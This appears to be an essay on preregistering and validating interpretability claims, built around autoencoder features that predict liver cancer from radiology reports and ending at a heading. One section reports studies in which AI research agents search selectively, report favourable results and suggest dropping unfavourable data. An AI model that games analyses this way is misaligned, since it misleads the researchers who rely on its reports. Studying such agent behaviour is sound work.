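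Doctors often order laboratory tests because they suspect a disease, and they test sicker patients more often, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* points out. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that surgical patients with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. The laboratory model in Holland and colleagues' study receives the type and time of each test as well as the result, so a feature could respond to the decision to test. Holland and colleagues suspect that two features based on heart recordings do this.

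The rule for controls may also create associations. If follow-up ends at death, a patient who dies in the second year without the diagnosis is left out, while one who receives the diagnosis and then dies counts as a case. The controls are then all survivors, so any sign of serious illness will be rarer among them. This could help explain why some features predicted more than half of the 141 diagnoses. The rule may also have the opposite effect, because people with long hospital records tend to be sicker than average. Either bias could appear in all four cohorts.

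The case counts reflect differences in coding between the cohorts. The discovery cohort had 341 cases of stage III chronic kidney disease and 93 of stage IV. The Mayo cohort had four of stage III and 120 of stage IV, although patients normally pass through stage III first. Of the 32 associations for a metastatic cancer feature, 25 reproduced in the internal test, 26 at the first external site and none at Mayo. Holland and colleagues think coding differences probably explain the result at Mayo. Similar coding could also help a misleading association reproduce.

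The first external site may also be less independent than "external" suggests. A screenshot in the paper labels one test cohort "tri-valley", the name of a community hospital in Stanford's health system. If that cohort is the first external site, it may share record systems and coding rules with Stanford, and Mayo is the only test site in a separate organisation.

Stanford's diagnosis coding could even have shaped the image features. Blankemeier and colleagues trained Merlin to predict diagnosis codes from 15,331 scans and tested it on 5,137. The autoencoders' training set and the internal test set are exactly these sizes, so they almost certainly contain the same scans. Merlin's training labels came from the time of the scan, so they would not have revealed later diagnoses, but they would have encouraged Merlin to represent whatever distinguished patients with different codes at Stanford.

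The most widely predictive feature, I87, is also the hardest to interpret. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 95%, 97% and 76% of these associations reproduced in the three held-out cohorts. Holland and colleagues cannot say what it represents. It correlates with earlier gallbladder removal, but this did not explain its associations. When the researchers masked parts of 15 scans, the feature responded most to the spleen, the liver, nearby veins and the start of the small intestine. This makes an artefact at the edge of the image unlikely, but the feature could still reflect either an unknown sign of disease or the visible effects of past treatment.

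Checking the diagnoses by hand would help. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared automated record searches with carefully checked data on pneumonia and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the estimated death rate. The four cohorts contain only 66 case scans for liver cancer, so doctors could read every patient's chart. Holland and colleagues suggest such a review and say stronger validation would require following new patients, with diagnostic criteria set in advance.

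### Testing the label itself

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, had earlier used a similar method to find which properties of a text predict an outcome. The outcomes they studied were clicks on headlines, star ratings in restaurant reviews, and the party of the speaker in US Congress speeches. For each dataset, they selected 20 predictive features and had a language model describe each one.

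They then tested the descriptions without the features. A second language model read held-out texts and marked whether each description applied, and the researchers used a regression to test whether these marks predicted the outcome. The significance threshold was 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. Of 60 descriptions, 45 passed, while none of three rival methods had more than 24 pass. To prevent leaks, the researchers kept all excerpts from the same speech in one split and allowed no headline to appear in both the training and held-out sets.

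This closes a gap in the R85 result, where the disease test used the feature's activity and a separate test checked its label. A feature can predict an outcome because of something its label omits. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the possible difference:

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(label absent), P(feature inactive))

*S* is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. Recall is how often the label applies when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the label applies. If both are 75% and the property is rare, the values of *S* for the feature and the label can differ by about 0.25. That margin is too wide to be useful for liver cancer, which followed only 0.4% of the eligible scans in the discovery cohort. Researchers would have to judge whether "cirrhosis and varices" describes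 each new report and test directly whether those judgements predict liver cancer.

A description can pass a test on held-out data and still be misinterpreted. The strongest marker of Republican speeches was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine procedural request in Congress. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and handled much of the procedural business. The association reproduced in the held-out speeches because they came from the same Congress. Speeches from a Congress under Democratic control would better test whether the phrase marks the party or the majority.

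Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give another example, in which talk of national parks can predict a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. To correct for this, they compare speeches within groups that the researcher specifies, such as speeches on the same topic. They subtract each group's average from both the feature and the outcome, and give small groups more weight. In a simulated test where the relevant texts were scarce, this method recovered the planted differences with a score of 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for the original selection method. The correction works only for groups that the researcher specifies and has the data to define.

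## Keeping discovery apart from the test

Holland and colleagues froze their features before the test, which is one way to keep a search from influencing the test that follows it. Researchers have several other ways, described here roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Labels, splits and spare models

The easiest method is to leave the analysis unchanged and label it exploratory afterwards. This helps readers avoid mistaking a hypothesis for a tested result, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. *Don’t Interfere with my Art*, a blog post about model building in psychology, argues that after free exploration, p-values, confidence intervals and Bayes factors all lose their usual meaning. With p-values, nobody knows how many comparisons to correct for. Bayesians may count the same evidence twice when a pattern in the data makes an unlikely model seem worth testing and they then test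 it on the same data.

A researcher who sets some examples aside before searching can properly test the findings on them. Suppose there are 2,000 film reviews and 10,000 features, of which 100 have a true correlation of 0.10 with the verdicts and the rest have none. The standard error of a correlation is about 1/√*n*, so a correlation of 0.10 is about 4.5 standard errors from zero with 2,000 reviews and 3.2 with 1,000. Halving the sample lowers the chance of detecting it at the 5% level from 99% to 89%. If the reviews are split in half, a feature must pass this test on the first 1,000 and again, in the same direction, on the other 1,000.

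| Design | Real features kept | False features kept |
|---|---|---|
| One search of all 2,000 reviews at the 5% level | 99 | 495 |
| Search 1,000 reviews, retest on the other 1,000 | 78 | 12 |
| One search of all 2,000 reviews at the 0.125% level | 89 | 12 |

Holding back half of the reviews removes about 483 false features but loses 21 real ones. A stricter threshold on all the data removes just as many false features and loses fewer real ones, so researchers who can count every test they ran may not need to split the data. Splitting is more useful when they can't count their tests because they also tried other layers or rewrote labels. Those choices could not have depended on the held-out reviews, so researchers don't need to list them.

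The loss of power is larger for weak effects. If the researcher tests a single feature with a true correlation of 0.06, halving the sample lowers the power from about 77% to 48%. Someone who studies film reviews can collect more reviews to make up for this, but a hospital with only six cases of liver cancer can't easily set three aside.

A held-out set can also be used for only one test. If a researcher tries ten useless features on it, one after another, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. And both halves of the data share any peculiarities of their source, such as the habits of one website's reviewers.

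Researchers can also hold back whole networks, as Li and Sreedhar did with models trained from three reserved seeds. This guards against findings that are true of only one training run, which testing new prompts on the same network would not reveal. Training the extra networks requires more computing.

Researchers have to name the reserved models in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* illustrates why with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied the model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as proof that the finding is robust.

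### A holdout that answers a limited number of questions

In *The reusable holdout*, published in *Science* in 2015, Dwork and colleagues described a way to use held-out data repeatedly. Researchers never see the data. They send questions to a program, and each question must have an average over examples as its answer, such as the share of reviews for which a feature predicts the right verdict. The program calculates the answer on both the exploration data and the holdout, then follows this rule:

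- If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, return the answer from the exploration data.
- Otherwise, return the holdout answer with some random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. Suppose the threshold is four percentage points and the feature classifies 62% of the exploration reviews correctly. If it classifies 61% of the holdout correctly, the program returns 62%, and the researcher learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If it classifies 52% of the holdout correctly, the program might return 53%, which reveals the overfitting but uses part of the budget.

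The method works because overfitting to a holdout requires information about its accidental patterns. An answer copied from the exploration data reveals almost nothing about those patterns, and the noise in the other answers hides the effect of any single example. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the number of failed questions allowed.

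Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with 10,000 variables and random labels, with 10,000 examples in each set. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout to help choose about 500 variables, the resulting classifier was 63% accurate on that holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst accessed the holdout only through the program, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

This method gives less precise answers and needs a much larger holdout than a single test would. It also handles only questions about averages, so it can't cover the qualitative part of interpretability, such as reading reviews to find a label for a feature. Once someone has read the held-out reviews, adding noise to later answers does not help.

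### Hidden outcomes and new data

In a masked analysis, researchers see the real data, except that someone else has scrambled the outcome. *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a psychology project that combined masking with preregistration. The plan set out the modeller's task, and the modeller then received a dataset with the main outcome shuffled. This let the modeller choose a model that suited the data without knowing which models would give the desired result.

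Masking partly answers Rubin's objection that surprises in the data force researchers to depart from their plans. With masked data, researchers can find missing values or a strange distribution and adapt the analysis before anyone knows the result. Unlike splitting, masking doesn't sacrifice any data. But it needs a second person to keep the key, and the shuffled data can't reveal problems in how the outcome relates to the other variables.

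Masking also fails if researchers can work out the hidden values. Hiding the labels on film reviews, for example, wouldn't work, because anyone can tell the verdict by reading the review. Masking would work better for diagnoses. It would also work better for interventions if a colleague ran both the real intervention and a random comparison, then returned the results labelled only A and B.

Researchers who have nobody to mask the data can try out their analysis on simulated data. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, recommends simulating data from the researcher's own assumptions about the world and testing the analysis on it before registering the plan. This can expose a plan that has no chance of detecting the expected effect, but it won't reveal the quirks of the real dataset.

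Data created after registration give the strongest protection, because no earlier analysis could have used them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested this idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, language models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been chosen about half the time, and a result of 53% or more counted as a successful hack. Of 44 such hacks, 32 failed on the next model released. In the registered test, which covered both tasks, six of seven hacks failed.

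The method removed nearly all of the benefit of searching. By a count of the published results, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and settings reached 53% on the diary task. Settings that had reached 53% on one model did so again on the next model 27% of the time, barely more often than settings picked at random. But the threshold was too loose if a quarter of random settings could pass it. With only 100 pairs of diaries, a score of 53% could easily occur by chance, and testing the settings on the next model does not fix that.

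The median wait for the next eligible model was 10.3 days. Waiting for new patients to develop liver cancer takes years.

### What counts as having seen the test

Lange and colleagues require, at minimum, that confirmation use test data that differ from the data that produced the hypothesis. In interpretability, the original data can be hard to identify because a feature passes through several stages before anyone makes a claim about it.

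| Earlier use of the examples | What it may have influenced | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training the autoencoder | Which features exist | Avoid, or disclose |
| Labelling the feature | The wording of the claim | No |
| Choosing the layer, metric or threshold | The analysis | No |
| Serving as a pattern for new prompts | The choice of wording | Only for claims about that wording |
| Training the language model itself | Memorised answers | Avoid, or disclose |
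| Appearing in other people's studies of the same model | What the researcher expects | Disclose what is already known |

Choosing the layer by its accuracy on the test reviews is a more serious exposure than training the autoencoder on them, because it uses the verdicts directly. Training the autoencoder fits its features to the texts but does not use the verdicts, so it cannot favor features that happen to match them.

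Published work is the hardest kind of exposure to avoid. Researchers have published so many studies of how GPT-2 small identifies the person who receives an object that anyone new to the task already knows much of what they will find. They can still register a prediction, but if it succeeds, that may show only that they read the earlier papers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that nobody can prevent researchers from examining a released model before they register, either.

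A researcher can still use one model for both the search and the test if they fix the features, metric and prompts between the two. A trained network produces the same activity whenever it reads the same text under the same conditions, apart from tiny rounding differences, so repeating an experiment on the same prompts adds no evidence. The test needs new prompts, and any choice left open lets the researcher keep searching during it. They could replace a feature that fails with a neighbouring one, switch the metric from a drop in the probability of "negative" to a change in the ranking of words, or keep only the prompts on which the intervention works.

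Researchers can fix the prompts by fixing the rule for drawing them, such as 1,000 reviews chosen at random from those published after a certain date. A successful test then shows that the finding holds for reviews of that kind in that model, but not whether it holds in other models.

The earlier search will always affect the plan to some extent. The registration form in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* therefore has questions about how many prompt versions the researchers tried, which models they used during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts first is legitimate, but readers should know that the registered prompt may have been the most favourable of the 15.

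### When to register

Researchers who register only a late claim still have to decide when to stop exploring. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends setting a time limit for curiosity-driven exploration, and the company's interpretability team aims for two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that would show whether their insight is real, and move on if they can't find one. The task can simply be a prediction that might fail. For example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The researchers could register the prediction after choosing the task and before running it.

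The history of Google DeepMind's team supports checking sooner. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with few active features. In hindsight, the team says it learned far more from testing them on tasks. The prediction that classifiers built on a few of these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, for example, turned out to be largely false.

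*Don't Interfere with my Art* also favours registering late, but proposes a very short registration for the early stage. It would state that the work is purely exploratory and that readers should ignore its inferential statistics. Writing it would take minutes and make it harder to later present the work as confirmatory.

Laboratory biologists face a similar question of timing, since one small experiment often determines the next. Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, note that few life scientists preregister and ask whether the format could suit them better. Pellegrini and Toelch (2026), in *The long horizon of animal study preregistration*, report 550 preregistered preclinical studies worldwide as of 2025. They also discuss a survey in which nearly half of Swiss animal researchers had never heard of preregistration.

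Trying preregistration may change how researchers see its drawbacks. *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research* reports interviews in which people who had never preregistered worried that rivals would steal their ideas, while people who had done so thought a dated record protected them. Those with experience also mentioned better planning and faster writing. These are opinions, and people who expected to benefit may have been the most likely to try preregistration.

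Researchers waste less effort if they write plans only for ideas that survive exploration. If one idea in ten survives two weeks of exploration, registering every idea at the start means that nine of every ten plans are for abandoned work. Even a late plan may not be worth writing for a quick intervention that any reader can repeat on fresh prompts.

### Agents that search before anyone registers

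The forum post *outrunning your headlights* observes that researchers used to ask whether an analysis was worth running because building it took effort. AI agents have removed much of that effort. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents may produce publishable claims faster than scientists can check them.

The clearest evidence that agents search for favourable results is in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The researchers gave each agent a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, such as that immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They asked for rigorous analysis but did not ask for any particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, seeing the results as it went, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

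In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they explored, and again when they chose what to report. This happened on all four questions studied. On the immigration question, the final gap was 0.020, compared with 0.028 among human researchers with opposing views. Even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any true relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

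Reviewers could not have caught this by reading the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they read. A run of 100 analyses cost only about $1.68.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question and found that a stated belief left the average estimates of both Claude Code and Codex almost unchanged over 20 runs each. Their results may differ from Miao's because Miao's agents had to choose a single result from a long search, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

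A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates changed little. Codex's count rose only from three to five. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mostly to missing decision rules, because 12 of the 20 plans gave no criterion for support. But from their counts, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under the neutral prompt. An agent that writes its own rule can make it lenient or ignore it, so a person should fix the rule beforehand and have a separate program apply it.

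Selection also occurs without such instructions. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. Both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, though neither trained on the test data. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people compare versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and the agent sometimes suggested dropping unfavourable days.

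Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had agents reproduce findings from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry and then change the analytical choices one at a time. They flagged a possible major change in 55 of 579 findings. Experts reviewed ten of these and rejected nine, leaving one for further review. The result suggests that many medical conclusions survive reasonable changes in analysis. It doesn't contradict Miao's, because changing single choices in a published analysis is a milder test than letting an agent build its own.

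### Logs and locked test data

Agents can record every analysis they run, which people rarely do. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in automated research. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. They want journals to require logs and code. The product-testing agent's team now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or dates and for exclusions added after the results.

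Miao and colleagues also use logs to measure how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

The shares come from thousands of logged analyses that passed review. Of the results that human teams reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% that random choice would give. A low m-value is a reason to ask how the researchers chose their analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. An unusual method may be the best one, and the m-value depends on which analyses the agents try.

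A log's main weakness is that it covers only the runs someone recorded. A researcher can explore on one computer and produce a clean log on another. If the model is downloadable, no outside company has a record of the exploratory runs.

Locked test data avoid this problem. Suppose a third party collects 1,000 new reviews and shows them to nobody. The researcher submits the frozen feature, the intervention and the decision rule, and the third party runs the test once. The researcher's agents may have tried ten thousand analyses beforehand, but they could not have tuned any of those analyses to these reviews. The test is therefore valid even if the log is incomplete or the researcher is dishonest about the search.

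A custodian has to collect the data, run other people's code and keep the results secret. A simple formatting error could waste the only attempt. Hospitals are natural custodians of diagnoses because they already control access to them. For prompts, a rival research group could do the job. If 20 agents each submit a different useless feature, at least one will probably pass by chance, so the custodian must also refuse further attempts, correct for the number of attempts, or return only noisy answers, as Dwork and colleagues proposed.

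## What a registered interpretability claim would specify

A custodian can run a locked test only if the researchers' instructions leave nothing to decide. Psychologists would recognise most of these instructions, but not the feature, which exists only because someone trained a particular autoencoder on a particular model. The plan should therefore start by specifying the feature.

### Pinning down the feature

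The name R85 identifies a feature only within the autoencoder it came from. A plan should therefore specify the model, its version, the layer, the autoencoder and the feature's number, and give a hash of each file so that anyone can check that the custodian used the right ones. It should also specify how texts are prepared before they are given to the model. Holland and colleagues, for example, used only the findings section of each radiology report. If a new hospital doesn't divide its reports into sections, someone should decide which sentences to use before anyone knows which patients developed cancer.

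The activation rule defines when the feature counts as active. Holland's autoencoder keeps the 40 highest-scoring features for each report and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can become inactive just because others scored higher. "Active" might mean any value above zero, or it might mean a value in the top quarter of those above zero, which is how Holland and colleagues chose reports for labelling.

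Researchers should also freeze the exact wording of the label and test it on realistic data. Holland and colleagues gave a language model the label and 40 shuffled reports, told it that exactly half matched, and asked it to sort them. Real reports are far from evenly split. Suppose a reader using the label recognises 90% of the reports that activate the feature and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. In the balanced set, 90% of the accepted reports activate the feature. If only 2% of all reports activate it, that figure falls to about 16%, because the wrongly accepted reports come from a much larger group.

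The feature may also disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder. Training starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M from three random starts, keeping the text and its order the same. They called a feature stable if both of the other dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The outcome depended heavily on how many features the autoencoder could use at once:

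| Features active per input | Share of dictionary in regular use | Share of dictionary that was stable |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At the last setting, most features in the dictionary rarely fired, but even among those that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. Using the same text in the same order for every run probably made matches easier to find. An earlier study that Lim and colleagues cite found only 30% overlap between two autoencoders trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

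A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well and still contain features that don't reappear in another training run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens (word fragments). After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already nearly as good as the reference run's, but only 2% of the features had a close match in that run. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

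A plan can therefore include a retraining check, in which the researchers train at least two more autoencoders and look for the feature in each. A match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and a correlation of at least 0.5 between the two features' activity on the same text. Lim and colleagues used the correlation condition to make sure that matched features fire together. Typical matches correlated at 0.90, while the next-best candidates hardly correlated.

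Where retraining costs too much, Lim and colleagues offer a rough substitute that uses six statistics from a single run. With it, they could rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a feature lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions were more stable. But the formula they fitted on Pythia did worse than chance on GPT-2 small until they rescaled the statistics for that model. The method can help a researcher choose which features to study, but it is weak evidence about any single feature.

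The consequences of losing the feature depend on the claim. If the claim is that this particular detector predicts liver cancer, a hospital can keep using the frozen file, just as it could keep using a blood test that nobody knows how to reinvent. The claim that the text model has a separate unit for cirrhosis fails, because the unit turned out to depend on the random start. Researchers should say in the plan which claim they are making, or they could quietly retreat from the second to the first. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that finding the feature again doesn't validate its label either.

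### Claiming no more than the test can show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make claims that require a different kind of evidence from the kind they report. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

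The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in some layer predicts refusals, researchers can claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activity makes the model refuse, they can claim that the change causes refusals under the conditions they tested. They still can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new kind of trick prompt.

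Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly grade the evidence for different claims about features. The table below applies ideas from both papers to the film-review example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Disappointment" describes the feature | The label picks out active texts among new ones, including near misses | Whether the model uses the feature |
| The feature predicts an outcome | New data, and a comparison with simpler predictors | Whether the feature, or what it tracks, causes the outcome |
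| Removing the feature changes the verdict | The intervention on new reviews, with matched control features | Whether the model normally reaches its verdict this way |
| The model uses the feature to reach its verdict | Tests of the steps before and after the feature, and of other possible routes | Whether it does so on other kinds of text |

A claim about disease belongs in the second row, with patients as the new data. Verbs such as "represents" or "controls" fit several rows, so a plan should instead state what the researchers will measure.

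The gap between the second and third rows can be large. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment on features from two Pythia models, at two layers each. The researchers used 60% of their text to train the autoencoders, 20% to find the next word most strongly associated with each feature, and the last 20% for interventions. They kept a feature only if its word followed at least four times as often as usual when the feature was active. All 16 meaningless features they constructed failed this requirement, so it looked like a good filter.

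They then took the 150 features with the strongest associations from each of the four set-ups and removed them one at a time. A feature passed if removing it hurt the prediction of its associated word more than the prediction of other words, by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the features that could be tested, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with other words. The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the tested features didn't have the expected effect when removed.

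For an intervention claim, the plan also has to describe the edit, including its strength and the positions it changes. Guo and colleagues found that a prediction based on the model's gradient stayed accurate when they pushed features up to their highest observed activity. At five times that strength, the actual effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half. A claim that a feature "affects the verdict" may therefore be true only at some strengths. A feature may also fire only on words in the middle of a review, so an edit to the last word would miss it.

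The researchers must also decide what to do with the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If they replace the activity *h* with the autoencoder's version of it, they lose this part, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping it:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here *D* is the dictionary, *z* the original feature strengths and *z′* the edited ones. The edit changes only the feature. But even an edit this precise can change a model's answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which this happened, so the researchers could control the answer but hadn't found how the model normally arrives at it.

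Finally, the claim should specify the direction of the effect and the smallest size that would matter, because with enough data even a trivial effect will differ reliably from zero. The researchers should justify that threshold and commit to reporting an interval estimate along with whether the effect met it, so that readers who disagree about what matters can apply their own threshold.

### Data, comparisons and a rule for deciding

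People find it hard to write a plan with no gaps. In Hofman and colleagues' trial, one student considered registering both the average and the most common value for filling in missing answers. Others named a metric for several categories without saying how they would average it across them. Another wanted to register two versions of the prediction problem, which is acceptable only if the student also specifies which result will count or commits to reporting both. An easy way to find such gaps is to run the finished code on invented data, because a program stops at a missing decision that is easy to overlook in prose.

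The plan should give the source of the test data, the rule for drawing examples, the exclusions and the sample size. The number of informative examples usually matters more than the total. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers had to drop 191 of the 600 selected features because their words appeared too rarely in the last 20% of the text. They could have counted the words before fixing the split, without looking at any intervention results.

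Comparisons should include randomly chosen features that fire about as often as the claimed one, and a much simpler method, such as a word search. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than into the baselines. The plan should therefore give each baseline the same data and tuning as the feature, and finalise both at the same time. For claims about what a model has learned, the plan should also include the comparison with randomised copies of the network.

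Researchers should also list a few alternative analyses and say how many must agree. One analysis should still decide the main result, or the researchers could choose among the alternatives later.

Some outcomes should void the test instead of counting for or against the claim. The Pythia experiment, for example, included positive controls, directions that should have affected the chosen word because they came from the model's own gradient. In the two set-ups with the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is not very informative. In the other two, the test detected 90% of the positive controls but passed only 40% of the features. Those failures are more informative, although a test that detects strong, purpose-built directions may miss subtler ones.

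No plan will foresee everything, so deviations should go into a dated log that says who had seen which results at the time.

### A plan for R85

Suppose a team wants to test whether R85 predicts liver cancer at a hospital that took no part in the original study. Holland and colleagues have released the autoencoder and the values for scaling its inputs, so the team doesn't have to retrain anything.

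The first step is to calculate how many cases the test needs. When a disease is rare, there are so many controls that almost all of the uncertainty comes from the cases. If the feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cases' average is β above the controls' average, where β is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The average of *n* cases has a variance of 1/*n*, so the estimated β has roughly the same variance.

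For 90% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true β must lie 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors from the value the team wants to rule out:

cases ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln true ratio − ln comparison ratio)²

The odds ratios at the two external sites were 1.73 and 1.64, so 1.65 is a reasonable guess for a new hospital. Its logarithm is 0.5008. To distinguish this odds ratio from 1, whose logarithm is 0, the team divides the numerator, 10.5, by 0.5008² and finds that it needs about 42 cases.

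But showing that R85 has *some* association would not be very interesting. Suppose the team decides that an odds ratio below 1.3 is too weak to matter. At 1.3, a patient three standard deviations above average has about 2.2 times the usual odds, which is modest for such an unusual report. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.2624, so the difference is 0.2384 and the team needs 10.5 / 0.2384², or about 185 cases.

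The 185 cases needed are nearly three times the number of case scans in all four original cohorts. At Mayo, 27 of 6,263 eligible scans were cases, and at that rate 185 cases would require about 43,000 eligible scans. Few single hospitals could supply that many, so the plan has to allow for partner hospitals.

The formula may overestimate the number of cases needed, because R85 doesn't follow a bell curve. It is zero in most reports and very high in a few. The published results for Mayo imply a standard error of about 0.085, while the formula gives 0.19 for 27 cases. If the smaller figure is right, each case gave about as much information as the formula expects from five, and 36 cases could be enough instead of 185. But the smaller figure assumes that the log odds rise in a straight line up to the most extreme values of R85, and that repeated scans of one patient are independent. It is safer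 to plan for 185 cases and then simulate the test with the hospital's real R85 values and invented outcomes.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among patients who have an abdominal CT scan, higher R85 predicts a first diagnosis of liver cancer one to four years later. This is an association; the team makes no claim about cause. |
| Feature | R85 from the released report autoencoder, applied to the findings section, with hashes of all files. The team scales it with the discovery cohort's mean and standard deviation. |
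| Label | "Cirrhotic liver morphology and varices". A language model applies the label to every report, and a secondary analysis uses its answers in place of R85. |
| Patients | Each patient's first eligible scan from 2016 to 2021, leaving out anyone with an earlier diagnosis of liver cancer. |
| Outcome | The diagnosis codes from the original study. Two doctors who can't see R85 confirm each case from the patient's chart. |
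| Sample | A target of 185 confirmed cases and a minimum of 42. The custodian adds partner hospitals in a listed order, looking only at the number of cases. |
| Main analysis | Logistic regression on R85 alone, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio. |
| Known cirrhosis | A second regression adds age, sex and any cirrhosis diagnosis recorded before the scan. |
| Other comparisons | A search for "cirrhosis", "cirrhotic" and "varices" in the report, and 199 random report features that are active about as often. R85 must beat at least 190 of these features. |
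| Alternative analyses | Codes or confirmed cases; first or last scan; the original rule for controls or a survival model that keeps patients who die or leave. All eight combinations must give a ratio above 1.3. |
| Void if | Known cirrhosis fails to predict liver cancer, there are fewer than 42 cases, or the autoencoder explains less than 85% of the variation in the hospital's reports. |
| Deviations | A dated public log. The custodian runs the registered analysis in any case. |

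Several entries repair weaknesses in the original study, such as its repeated scans and inconsistent scaling. Known cirrhosis has a date limit because one of Holland and colleagues' comparisons counted codes recorded up to 30 days after the scan. A doctor may have entered such a code because of what the scan showed, which would make the comparison unfair to R85. The 85% limit is the level at which Holland and colleagues' software warns that a newly trained autoencoder fits poorly. The team can check it before registering because the check doesn't involve diagnoses.

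The decision rule has to cover every possible interval:

- If the whole interval lies above 1.3, the data support the claim.
- If the whole interval lies below 1.3, the claim fails.
- If the interval contains 1.3 but not 1, R85 predicts liver cancer, but the strength of the association is unsettled.
- If the interval contains both 1 and 1.3, the test is inconclusive.

Known cirrhosis is a hard baseline to beat, because its odds ratios in the original study were higher than R85's at either external site. R85 and the diagnosis also overlap, which makes it harder to measure what R85 adds. If they correlate at 0.6, the variance of the adjusted estimate grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56. Detecting an adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 with 90% power would then take about 240 cases, and 185 cases would give about 81% power.

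### Three ways the R85 test could turn out

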